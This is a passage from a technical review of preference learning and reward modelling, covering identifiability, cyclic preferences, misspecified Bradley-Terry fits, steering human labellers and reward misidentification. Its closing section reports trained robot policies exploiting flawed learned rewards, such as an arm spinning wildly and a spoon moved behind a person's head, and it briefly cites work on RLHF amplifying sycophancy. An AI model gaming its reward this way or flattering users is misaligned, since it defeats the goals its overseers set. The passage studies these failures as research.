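Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the preference model becomes

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of variation for each option. A large σ warns developers that something missing from the data affects how people judge that option.

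Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a public dataset of chatbot replies in which people judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They didn't give the model labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. The replies themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

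They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The two versions of the new method did worse when they used average scores, at 31% and 32%, but better when they scored each reply near the bottom of its range of scores, at 20% and 13%. Harmful replies often look helpful by one standard and terrible by the other, so their ranges are wide and scoring near the bottom penalises them. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

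### What anonymous choices can't reveal

In this version, the width of the range depends on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve and vary independently between options. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a class of estimators covering most practical methods can't reliably measure how much a preference varies between people if the answers are anonymous.

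*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for a 50–50 split in answers to a question. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one option and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the form may have forced them to pick. The clicks alone can't distinguish these cases, but two changes to the survey would.

| | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | People decline to choose, if allowed |
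|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In Saravanan and colleagues' model, the difference between the first two columns measures lasting disagreement between people. If InstructGPT's developers had asked labellers some questions twice, they could have estimated how much of the labellers' disagreement came from carelessness and how much from taste. The method assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, so someone who remembers and repeats an answer would make their preference seem firmer than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

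Anonymous pairs also can't show which types of people there are. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. But B is everyone's second choice and an obvious compromise in the first population, while C is in the second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with arguing that pairwise labels alone can be insufficient in such cases, and Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more replies. InstructGPT's labellers gave such rankings, but the team broke them into pairs to train its single reward model.

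### When a group's preferences run in a cycle

Even if each person ranks the options consistently, a group may not. Suppose a third of users rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox.

If every pair appears equally often in the data, the standard fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Otherwise, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the learned reward depends on which pairs the developers sampled. With only A–B and B–C comparisons, the fit predicts that 80% of users would choose A over C, but only a third would.

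Nash learning from human feedback fits a preference model instead of a single reward. The model takes two replies and predicts the chance that "a randomly chosen annotator" prefers the first, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) puts it. The method then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. If preferences among three replies form a cycle with equal margins, as in rock-paper-scissors, that policy gives each reply a third of the time.

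This approach is harder to apply to an agent that acts for a long time, because the best policy might depend on everything that has happened so far. Colaço Carr and colleagues study a setting where a preference function compares any two steps of behaviour, and a policy is optimal if its steps are, on average, at least as good as those of any other policy. They prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random. A computer can find it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the task, as for ordinary rewards. The proof requires that no policy can leave the agent permanently stuck in one of several separate parts of the task. They also tested a neural-network version on 13 tasks. Their work shows that agents can do without a scalar reward, but how often people's preferences form cycles is a separate, empirical question.

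Giving up the scalar reward doesn't protect a minority either. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if one option beats every other by a majority, Nash learning chooses it every time. With the three replies about the grant, it would always choose A, which leaves the grant out, whereas the standard reward would choose the one-line compromise. Both methods count how many people prefer an option, not how much it matters to them.

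## What could be learned from unlimited comparisons?

Collecting more answers improves a learned reward only if the answers contain the missing information. To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues consider an ideal case in which a person follows a known preference model exactly and compares every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely many times. A program given this preference model then searches for the reward function and discount factor that best fit the answers. The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and clip length, every best fit has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward, even if the reward values differ.

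If a preference model fails this test, reward functions that lead to different behaviour can fit the answers equally well. Which one is learned then depends on something other than the person's answers, such as the network's starting values. Passing the test doesn't show that people follow the model, and the delivery-van study found that they only partly follow the regret model.

### A constant that the choices don't reveal

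In the task that deducts 1 point per move until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy takes the shortest route. If we add 2 to the reward for every move, each move earns 1 point, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. But the standard model predicts the same choices between clips of equal length under both rewards, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two rewards.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm if all runs have the same length, because every run then gains the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why researchers often fix the length of runs. Comparing clips of different lengths would also help, because those choices depend on the constant. If the reward is −1 per step, the standard model predicts that a viewer picks a two-step clip over a three-step one with probability 0.73. If the reward is +1 per step,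 it predicts that the viewer picks the three-step clip with probability 0.73.

Comparing clips of different lengths would not help Preference Transformer learn the overall level of its rewards. Its importance weights add up to one, so adding a constant to every reward changes the score of every clip by the same amount, whatever its length, and doesn't affect the comparison. People's answers therefore don't determine whether the network learns rewards that are all negative or all positive. The constant does affect the agent, which Kim and colleagues train on the unweighted rewards. In the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, a fall ends the run, so falling early can become the best policy if every reward is negative, while the agent gains by staying up if every reward is positive.

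The regret model's predictions do change with the constant, because the constant affects which actions are mistakes. At −1 per move, stepping into the goal is a best action and walking away from it is a mistake, while at +1 per move the reverse is true.

### A gamble that looks the same either way

Knox and colleagues also show that partial return can fail when people make no errors. In their example, an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person compares one-step clips of the three possible outcomes.

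| | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of the gamble | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | gamble | play safe |
| Order by partial return | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
| Order by regret | win and loss tie, then safe | safe, then win and loss tie |

Someone who judges by partial return puts the outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the program can't learn whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret approves of the gamble when it is a good bet, even in the clip that ends in a loss.

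The same thing can happen when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a reward of −4, but worse if each has a reward of −6. In both cases, a person who compares one-step clips without error prefers either step of the detour to the direct exit. Two-step clips would show which route is better here, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for any fixed clip length.

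Under the partial return model, comparisons of one-step clips also can't reveal the discount factor. Suppose a robot can take 1 point now or wait one step for 3. Waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9, since 0.9 × 3 is 2.7, and worse with a factor of 0.2. But the partial return of a single step is just its reward, so the factor has no effect on the predicted choices. The same applies to comparisons of single chatbot replies. Under the regret model, the factor affects the predicted choices even for one-step clips.

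A ranking settles some questions even if it doesn't show how much better one run is than another. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, consider a complete ranking of all possible runs. They prove that one policy is at least as good as another under every scoring that respects the ranking if and only if, for every n, it is at least as likely to produce one of the n best runs. Neither the gamble nor playing safe passes this test against the other, because the gamble is more likely to produce the best outcome, but playing safe is more likely to produce one of the best two.

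### Why regret is identifiable

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof covers any rule under which a person picks the clip with less regret more than half the time and splits ties evenly. Such rules include the logistic curve and choosing without errors.

The proof relies on regret having a known minimum, zero, which a clip reaches exactly when every action in it is a best action. So the clips that never lose the majority of choices to another clip are exactly those made up of best actions. Since the data include every possible clip, these winners together contain all the best actions in every state, and the best policies are those that use only these actions. Any reward that fits the choices must produce the same winners, so it has the same best policies.

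The theorem still assumes, as the regret model does, that the viewer recognises the best action in every state and judges decisions rather than luck. Someone who goes by how much better off the agent is afterwards will rank the win above the safe option and the loss below it, whatever the prize. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that error-free choices of this kind fail the test too. The clips are also a problem in practice, because they often come from half-trained policies and may contain few stretches of perfect behaviour.

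### What random errors reveal

If the person in the gamble example makes errors that follow the logistic curve, partial return can distinguish the two prizes. The person picks the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 choices when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. Because the error rate depends on the size of the gap between the win and the safe outcome, a program with unlimited answers can measure that gap exactly.

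Nobody will collect enough answers to measure rates that low. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the person would pick the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time with the larger prize and 71% with the smaller one, and would pick the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time. Several thousand answers to each question could then show whether the win or the loss matters more.

This works only if errors depend on the gap and the program models that dependence correctly. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is, the program can't learn the sizes of the gaps from their answers. It will also infer the wrong sizes if it assumes a logistic curve and people's errors follow a different one.

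### Which changes to a reward matter?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a more general account. They work out which changes to the reward don't affect each kind of data, and which don't affect each use of the reward, such as finding the best policy. The data are good enough for a use if every change that doesn't affect the data also doesn't affect that use.

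They prove that a new reward R′ has the same best actions as the old one exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that, for every action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \leq \Psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that were best before and for no others. Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In other words, one can give each state any new value, as long as the best actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount.

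A well-known special case is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ assigns a number to each state. If Φ is higher nearer the goal, the added term acts as a bonus for progress. Moving away from the goal cancels the bonus, so the agent can't gain reward by going back and forth.

The next table gives the results for comparisons based on discounted partial return. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, a known discount factor and, where people make errors, a known logistic curve.

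| What people compare | What stays unknown | Is the best behaviour known? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with logistic errors | Rewards for steps that can't happen | Yes |
| Whole runs, with logistic errors | Rewards for steps the agent can't reach; potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | Yes |
| Clips of any length, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards; in some tasks, everything except their order and which are positive, zero or negative | Not in every task |
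| Gambles over whole runs, without errors | The same as for whole runs with errors, plus the scale | Yes |

The first row differs from the result of Knox and colleagues, who found partial return unidentifiable even with logistic errors, because the two results allow different comparisons. Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, including a comparison between one step and an empty clip. The probability of choosing the step is then the logistic function of its reward, which fixes the constant. Asking a person to compare a video with nothing seems impractical, but comparing two clips of different lengths would also fix the constant.

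One way to learn sizes from people who make no errors is to ask them directly whether they would take the gamble, as in the last row. In Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem, the same information comes from very long clips that repeat good and bad steps in different proportions.

Knowing the best behaviour in one environment may not be enough in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data depend only on the average reward of each action, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the environment later changes. This result applies to the regret model. For example, the model predicts the same choices for a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with even odds as for one that wins 1 or nothing, because both average 0.5. If the chance of winning later drops to 10%, the first gamble averages −7.9 and the second 0.1. Comparisons by partial return with logistic errors could have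 distinguished the gambles before the odds changed. So although regret is better for learning what to do now, partial return can be better for learning a reward that remains correct when the odds change.

Even when the answers determine the best behaviour, a program has to find a reward that fits them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to comparisons with four possible answers. It proves that fitting such data can always lead to a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves but that may not be the best.

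### When do rewards for single steps suffice?

So far, we have assumed that the person's preferences come from a Markovian reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows which preferences over runs can come from such a reward. If preferences satisfy only a condition called memorylessness, each step may need, besides its reward, a second number that multiplies all later rewards. If they also satisfy a condition called additivity, a plain sum of rewards is enough.

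Drago and colleagues provide a way to measure how far a set of preferences is from this form. They start with a complete ranking of all runs of a fixed length. The program gives each run a score u that respects the ranking, with 1 for the best run, 0 for the worst and a minimum gap between neighbours. At the same time, it chooses a reward for each combination of state, action and step number, so that the totals come as close as possible to the scores:

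$$\eta^* = \min_{u,\,r} \sum_{\text{runs}} \left(u(\text{run}) - \sum_{h} r_h(s_h, a_h)\right)^2$$

If the minimum gap is small enough, η* is zero exactly when Markovian rewards can reproduce the ranking. Otherwise, a policy that is best under the fitted reward loses at most 2√η* in average score, because each run's total is off by at most √η* and comparing two policies can double that error.

In the earlier example of sugar in tea, suppose the drinker has two chances to add a spoonful and wants exactly one, but the recorded state doesn't include how much sugar is in the cup. From best to worst, the drinker ranks adding sugar only at the first chance, only at the second, at neither, and at both. Ranking each single spoonful above none requires a higher reward for adding sugar than for adding nothing at each chance, but then two spoonfuls have the highest total. The smallest possible η* is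 about 0.25, so the guarantee allows a loss of 1. Since that is the whole distance from the best cup to the worst, the bound guarantees nothing here. A reward model with access to the history, such as Preference Transformer, could represent this ranking.

Drago and colleagues also let people decline to compare some runs. Each run may then need several scores, such as one for speed and one for safety. Finding the smallest number that works is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

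### What the fit converges to when the model is false

In practice, developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not it is true of their labellers. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, however the choices arise, the fit approaches the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. They measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores available to the model reproduces the real probabilities exactly, the best fit does so for every pair that people compared. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developers collected.

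But a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure value. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds exactly whenever the winning and losing replies to a prompt come from two independent sources. The score of a reply is then the logarithm of how much more often the winning source produces it than the losing source does. Suppose a developer always labels a strong model's replies as better than a weak model's. A reply that the strong model gives four times as often as the weak one gets a score of log 4, or 1.39, even if no one would care about the difference.

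Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows how a false model can reverse a ranking. He assumes that the log-odds of a choice, the quantity that Bradley-Terry sets equal to the gap in reward, are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the gap a person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the pair gets, and η is a habit such as preferring the first option. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the fit recovers the right ranking. In the next example, replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but some differences are easier to notice than others.

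| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | People who choose the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11, which ranks B above A. The Borda count also ranks B above A, since B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar reversal with two kinds of reply. When people compare replies of different kinds, the log-odds of their choices favour one kind, but the best fit gives that kind the lower average reward.

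Xing also gives a test for whether any set of scores can fit exactly. He assumes a finite set of options, a chain of comparisons linking all of them, and no pair on which everyone agrees. Under these assumptions, some set of scores fits exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores fits exactly.

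Xing applied this idea to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' replies. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Loops that no set of scores can fit made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The Bradley-Terry model is therefore slightly wrong for these votes. Xing notes that limited attention may not be the cause, since pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create loops.

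The larger difficulty in Xing's model is that developers can't separate reward, attention and habit using the choices alone. Any reward fits any set of choice probabilities if labellers have suitable habits. Even without habits, attention can account for gaps of any size, as long as the reward ranks each pair the way the majority does. An even split may mean that two replies are equally good or that nobody noticed a serious flaw in one of them. If no labeller notices a flaw, developers can't learn about it even from unlimited votes. To learn more, they would have to change what labellers see or how long they spend on each pair.

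*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that, for some sets of scoring functions, a loss close to the best achievable cannot guarantee a low rate of ranking errors for every dataset. The proof assumes that the set includes a function that gives every reply a score of zero and, for any given pair of replies, a function that ranks the pair correctly. It also assumes that for some pairs, such as near-synonyms, no function in the set can produce more than a tiny difference in score.

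Suppose the data consist of one such pair, people always prefer the same reply, and the largest possible difference in score is 0.01. The lowest achievable loss is then 0.688. Scoring both replies zero gives a loss of 0.693, almost as low, but doesn't rank the preferred reply first. Mohri and Zhong make a stronger claim in their abstract, that reducing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The theorem doesn't support this for the standard logistic loss, because every misranked pair adds at least 0.69 to the total, so an average loss near zero means few errors.

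One proposed remedy is to penalise the network unless it scores the preferred reply higher by some margin, which is smaller when the two replies have similar meanings. Misranking two replies that mean nearly the same thing usually does little harm. It does more harm when the network represents two replies almost identically but they differ in something people care about, such as one digit in a drug dose.

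## Can people be led to choose as the model assumes?

When people's choices don't fit a preference model, researchers usually look for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell and three colleagues, all of whom had worked on the 2022 delivery-van study, kept the models and tried to change how people choose. They argue that no model will fit perfectly, because people differ in ways that are hard to capture, and that even a perfect description of human choice might be too hard to compute with. It could then be easier to get people to choose as a convenient model assumes.

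### One task, several ways of steering people

The experiments used the delivery grid from 2022 and a similar game about a spaceship. As in 2022, people learned the rewards on practice maps and then compared short clips. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one preference model. The target was usually partial return (the sum of the rewards in a clip) or regret (how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best ones). They tried to steer people by showing them numbers, training them, or rewording the question.

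The table shows the share of choices that match the target model's, assuming it always picks the clip with the better score. People could also call two clips equal, so guessing would match less than 50% of the time. For the last column, the researchers used the target model to fit rewards to random subsets of each group's answers, then counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal.

| What changed | Target model | Control group | Steered group | Learned reward, against control |
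|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | better |
| | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | better |
| Training | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | worse |
| | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
| Training, then a new game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | better |
| | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |
| Wording of the question | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | better |
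| | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
| Wording, with chance events | change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
| | regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

The control groups' choices replicate the 2022 result. In all four experiments without chance events, regret predicts these choices better than partial return does, by 7 to 15 percentage points. The conclusions about the learned rewards have weaker support than the percentages, because the researchers reached them by comparing curves, without significance tests.

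### Numbers on the screen

The first experiment was a proof of concept. While comparing clips, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score", 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group of 42 saw neither. All of them answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and none were told to use the numbers. Many evidently did, since about three quarters of the choices agreed with the number shown. Each target model also gave a significantly higher probability to the choices of the group steered toward it than to the control group's choices (p < 0.01).

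No developer could show people the true partial return in practice, because calculating it requires the reward that the program is supposed to learn.

The improvement in the learned reward is also hard to interpret for partial return. To determine the constant in the reward, that model needs some pairs in which one clip ends early. Such pairs made up about 46% of the partial-return group's answers but only 21% of the control group's. Some of the improvement may have come from the clips rather than the number on the screen. The later experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same pairs.

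### Training people to use a rule

In the second experiment, each group had ten people, and each person compared 50 pairs of clips. One group learned to calculate a clip's "score so far", its partial return. Another learned to calculate its "biggest possible final score", the partial return plus the most the van could still score. Both clips in a pair started on the same square, so ranking them by this figure is the same as ranking them by regret. People practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and also learned what to ignore. For example, the partial-return group had to ignore how much the van might score later.

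Both groups conformed to their rule significantly better than the control group did (p < 0.01). But the question also changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" for the control group to "which path has the highest score so far?" for the partial-return group. A person can answer the second question by arithmetic, without preferring either path. The result shows that people can apply a rule they have just learned, though about a quarter of their answers still departed from it.

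Each group fitted its own target preference model best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the training therefore did more than teach people the rewards better, because a group that had only learned the rewards better should have fitted both models best.

The p-values are somewhat too low, since the tests treat several hundred choices as independent although they come from ten people in each group. Exclusions also weaken the random assignment. To get ten usable people per group, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Judging by the payments, set at $15 an hour, training also doubled the length of a session from about 15 minutes to 30.

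### Better conformity, worse reward

The program learned a better reward from people trained on regret than from the control group when it used the regret model. But when it used the partial-return model, it learned a worse reward from people trained on partial return than from the control group, even though the trained group's choices fitted that model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues overlook this case when they write in their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned reward.

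The team again attributes this to the constant. In 2022, they had picked pairs by hand to determine it. This time they built most clips from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection, so the data may have contained too few useful early endings. To check, they added 50 pairs in which one van reaches the destination early and the other is still driving. A program labeled these pairs by partial return. The partial-return model then led to near-optimal driving more often for every group. The regret model, which doesn't have this weakness, gave about the same results as before.

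So the missing pairs did matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the control group compared the same 500 pairs and still gave a better reward. The 2023 follow-up to the van study showed that a program assuming partial return can learn a useful reward from choices based on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this may be why the partial-return model learned good rewards from the people trained on regret. It could also explain the control group's result, since that group's choices were closer to regret than to partial return. If so, training people away from regret would have removed a pattern that happened to help the program.

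Getting people to choose as a model assumes is therefore useful only if the model can recover the reward from the clips they see. A developer who checked only how well the model predicts choices would have counted the partial-return training as a success.

### Taking the rule to a new game

Labellers on a real project can't practise with the true reward, because nobody has it. The researchers therefore tested whether a rule learned on the delivery grid carries over to the spaceship game, which looks different and has different rewards. Each group again had ten people.

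The partial-return training carried over to the second game, where the trained group's choices agreed with partial return 86% of the time. The regret training had no such effect, and agreement with regret was 73% with or without it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since working out the best possible future is laborious and people had just learned a second game. On a seven-point scale of difficulty staying focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated themselves worse at working out regret than the partial-return group did at working out partial return (4.6 against 6.0). The differences are significant, but 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. It may matter more that the control group already agreed with regret fairly often, which left less room for improvement.

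Oddly, the reward learned from the regret group's answers was still better than the one learned from the control group's. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that future training could teach people to judge decisions by intuition, without calculating.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes the least effort of the interventions and is the easiest to apply outside a grid, where a labeller may find partial return hard to grasp. Each group had nine people, who compared the same 500 pairs as in the training experiment, except for a tenth person's pairs. The control group again chose the path they preferred. To steer the second group towards partial return, the question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To steer the third towards regret, it asked which path "reflects better decision-making".

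Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten points (p = 0.016), but asking about decisions made no significant difference. People asked about immediate outcomes still tended to favour the van that ended up in a better position, so the wording only partly overrode their habit of looking ahead. Both questions improved the learned reward. In the training experiment it did not improve for partial return, perhaps because the question influenced people less than training did and left more of that habit in place.

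The last version added the tunnels with random exits, so that regret differs from the change in expected return, which includes luck. To steer people towards the change in expected return, the researchers asked them which path they would "prefer to start with". Neither question significantly improved the fit to its own target. The "start with" question instead made choices fit regret significantly better. Designers evidently can't rely on guessing how a question's wording will affect people's choices.

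This version also bears on whether people judge decisions or outcomes, which couldn't be settled from the 2022 data. The control group's choices matched the change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time. With ten people, that difference is too small to favour either measure.

### People who know they are training a machine

The training and wording experiments used the same clips and rewards, yet agreement with partial return ranged from about 54% to 76%, depending on how people were prepared and which question they were asked. The comparisons people give therefore depend partly on the interface used to collect them.

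What people believe their answers are for can also affect their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. The researchers told 110 people that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01).

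People who rejected unfair offers might have been acting in their own interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told some people that only others would face the AI. These people rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. The sacrifice was small, since rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents because players received only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round.

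Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. They also invited people back and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one the first time kept rejecting unfair offers, so the change seems to have become a habit.

It is less clear why people change their behavior when training AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers. Someone motivated by money should have accepted low offers, because accepting pays immediately and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. People rejected them anyway, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. In a WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool similarly says that participants "could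 just be taking the easy way out".

Bargaining over small sums is very different from comparing clips of robots, and these players were choosing for themselves, whereas a labeller judges someone else's behaviour. The shift is also not necessarily an error. If developers want to know how a machine should act, they may be right to collect answers given with the machine in mind. But it is a problem if they treat those answers as a record of what people would ordinarily choose.

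### Collecting preferences as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with how a question's wording and purpose affect the answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. Booth is also one of the four researchers behind the steering experiments.

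They find current practice weak by survey standards. Developers often fail to establish that a question measures what they intend, or to define the population whose views they want. They also tell labellers in advance what "good" behaviour means, then filter out or merge disagreements. On this account, developers already steer labellers, usually without a control group to measure the effect. For example, Preference Transformer's labellers followed written rules about fallen robots.

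Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers express no opinion, and that people construct others on the spot from cues in the context. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions rather than cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

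### Whose judgement does the program learn?

One objection to training labellers to follow a rule is that the program will learn the designer's judgement instead of theirs. The participants' ratings give this objection some support. After the training experiment, the researchers asked them how often they had agreed with the rule, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The regret group averaged 6.3, but the partial-return group averaged only 4.2, so many in that group were evidently giving answers they didn't fully believe in.

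Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how a person turns values into choices, not the values themselves. Someone who wants the van to make money can choose between vans by their earnings so far or by their prospects, with the same goal either way. This describes the delivery task fairly, since the researchers had given everyone the goal beforehand. For the same reason, the experiments can't test whether the training changes people's own values, which the researchers didn't measure before or after it.

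Outside the grid, it is harder to separate people's goals from how they express them. A labeller asked to pick the chatbot reply with "better immediate outcomes" may give less weight to honesty or to what the user learns, and a developer could not tell from the answers whether the labeller's goal had changed or only how they reported it. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that people form some preferences while answering, the labeller may have had no settled goal to preserve. A better test would start with participants' own goals, train only some participants to follow a rule, and later have everyone judge the resulting behaviour by their own standards.

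Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also propose asking people different questions and keeping the answers to each separate. With a lottery ticket, answers to one question would show that winning is better than losing, and answers to the other would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A program could learn from both if each answer were labeled with its question.

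## Do learned reward models recover what people value?

Careful questions and well-prepared labellers can make people's choices easier to learn from, but someone still has to check what the reward model learned. This means checking whether the model predicts choices outside its training data, and whether it matches the true reward in an experiment where researchers know it. It also means checking whether a policy trained on the model behaves as people want, and whether people still endorse that behaviour after thinking it over.

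A reward model can pass some of these tests and fail others. On one Hopper dataset, Preference Transformer's reward didn't match the true one, but the agent still hopped well, as agents trained on that dataset do with almost any reward. A reward model that predicts choices almost perfectly but produces terrible behaviour is more worrying.

### Irrelevant features in robot tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure on three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers recorded runs by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. A script compared the runs by their true reward, producing 52,326 training comparisons. The test set had 1,770 comparisons between other runs.

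| | Correct predictions on test set | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement-learning algorithm did not cause the failure, because it found a policy that scored highly on the learned reward. On the reaching task, that failed policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4.

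In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. High joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recorded runs, and the reward model had learned this correlation. It had little effect at the moderate speeds in the recordings, but the agent could raise its score enormously by spinning faster than any recorded arm. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly.

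Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the problem there was with a relevant input, the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's. In most runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed difference usually meant a better run. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the best score came from moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

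A reward model can also fail because an input is missing. In a robot feeding task where the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the goal but not to carry it out.

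Prediction accuracy did little to reveal these problems. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Directly measuring the distance between learned and true rewards helped only if the researchers chose the right situations for the comparison. They used EPIC, a method that ignores differences such as potential shaping. Rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true rewards than those learned from perfect answers when compared on the recorded behaviour, but further away when compared on the trained agents' behaviour.

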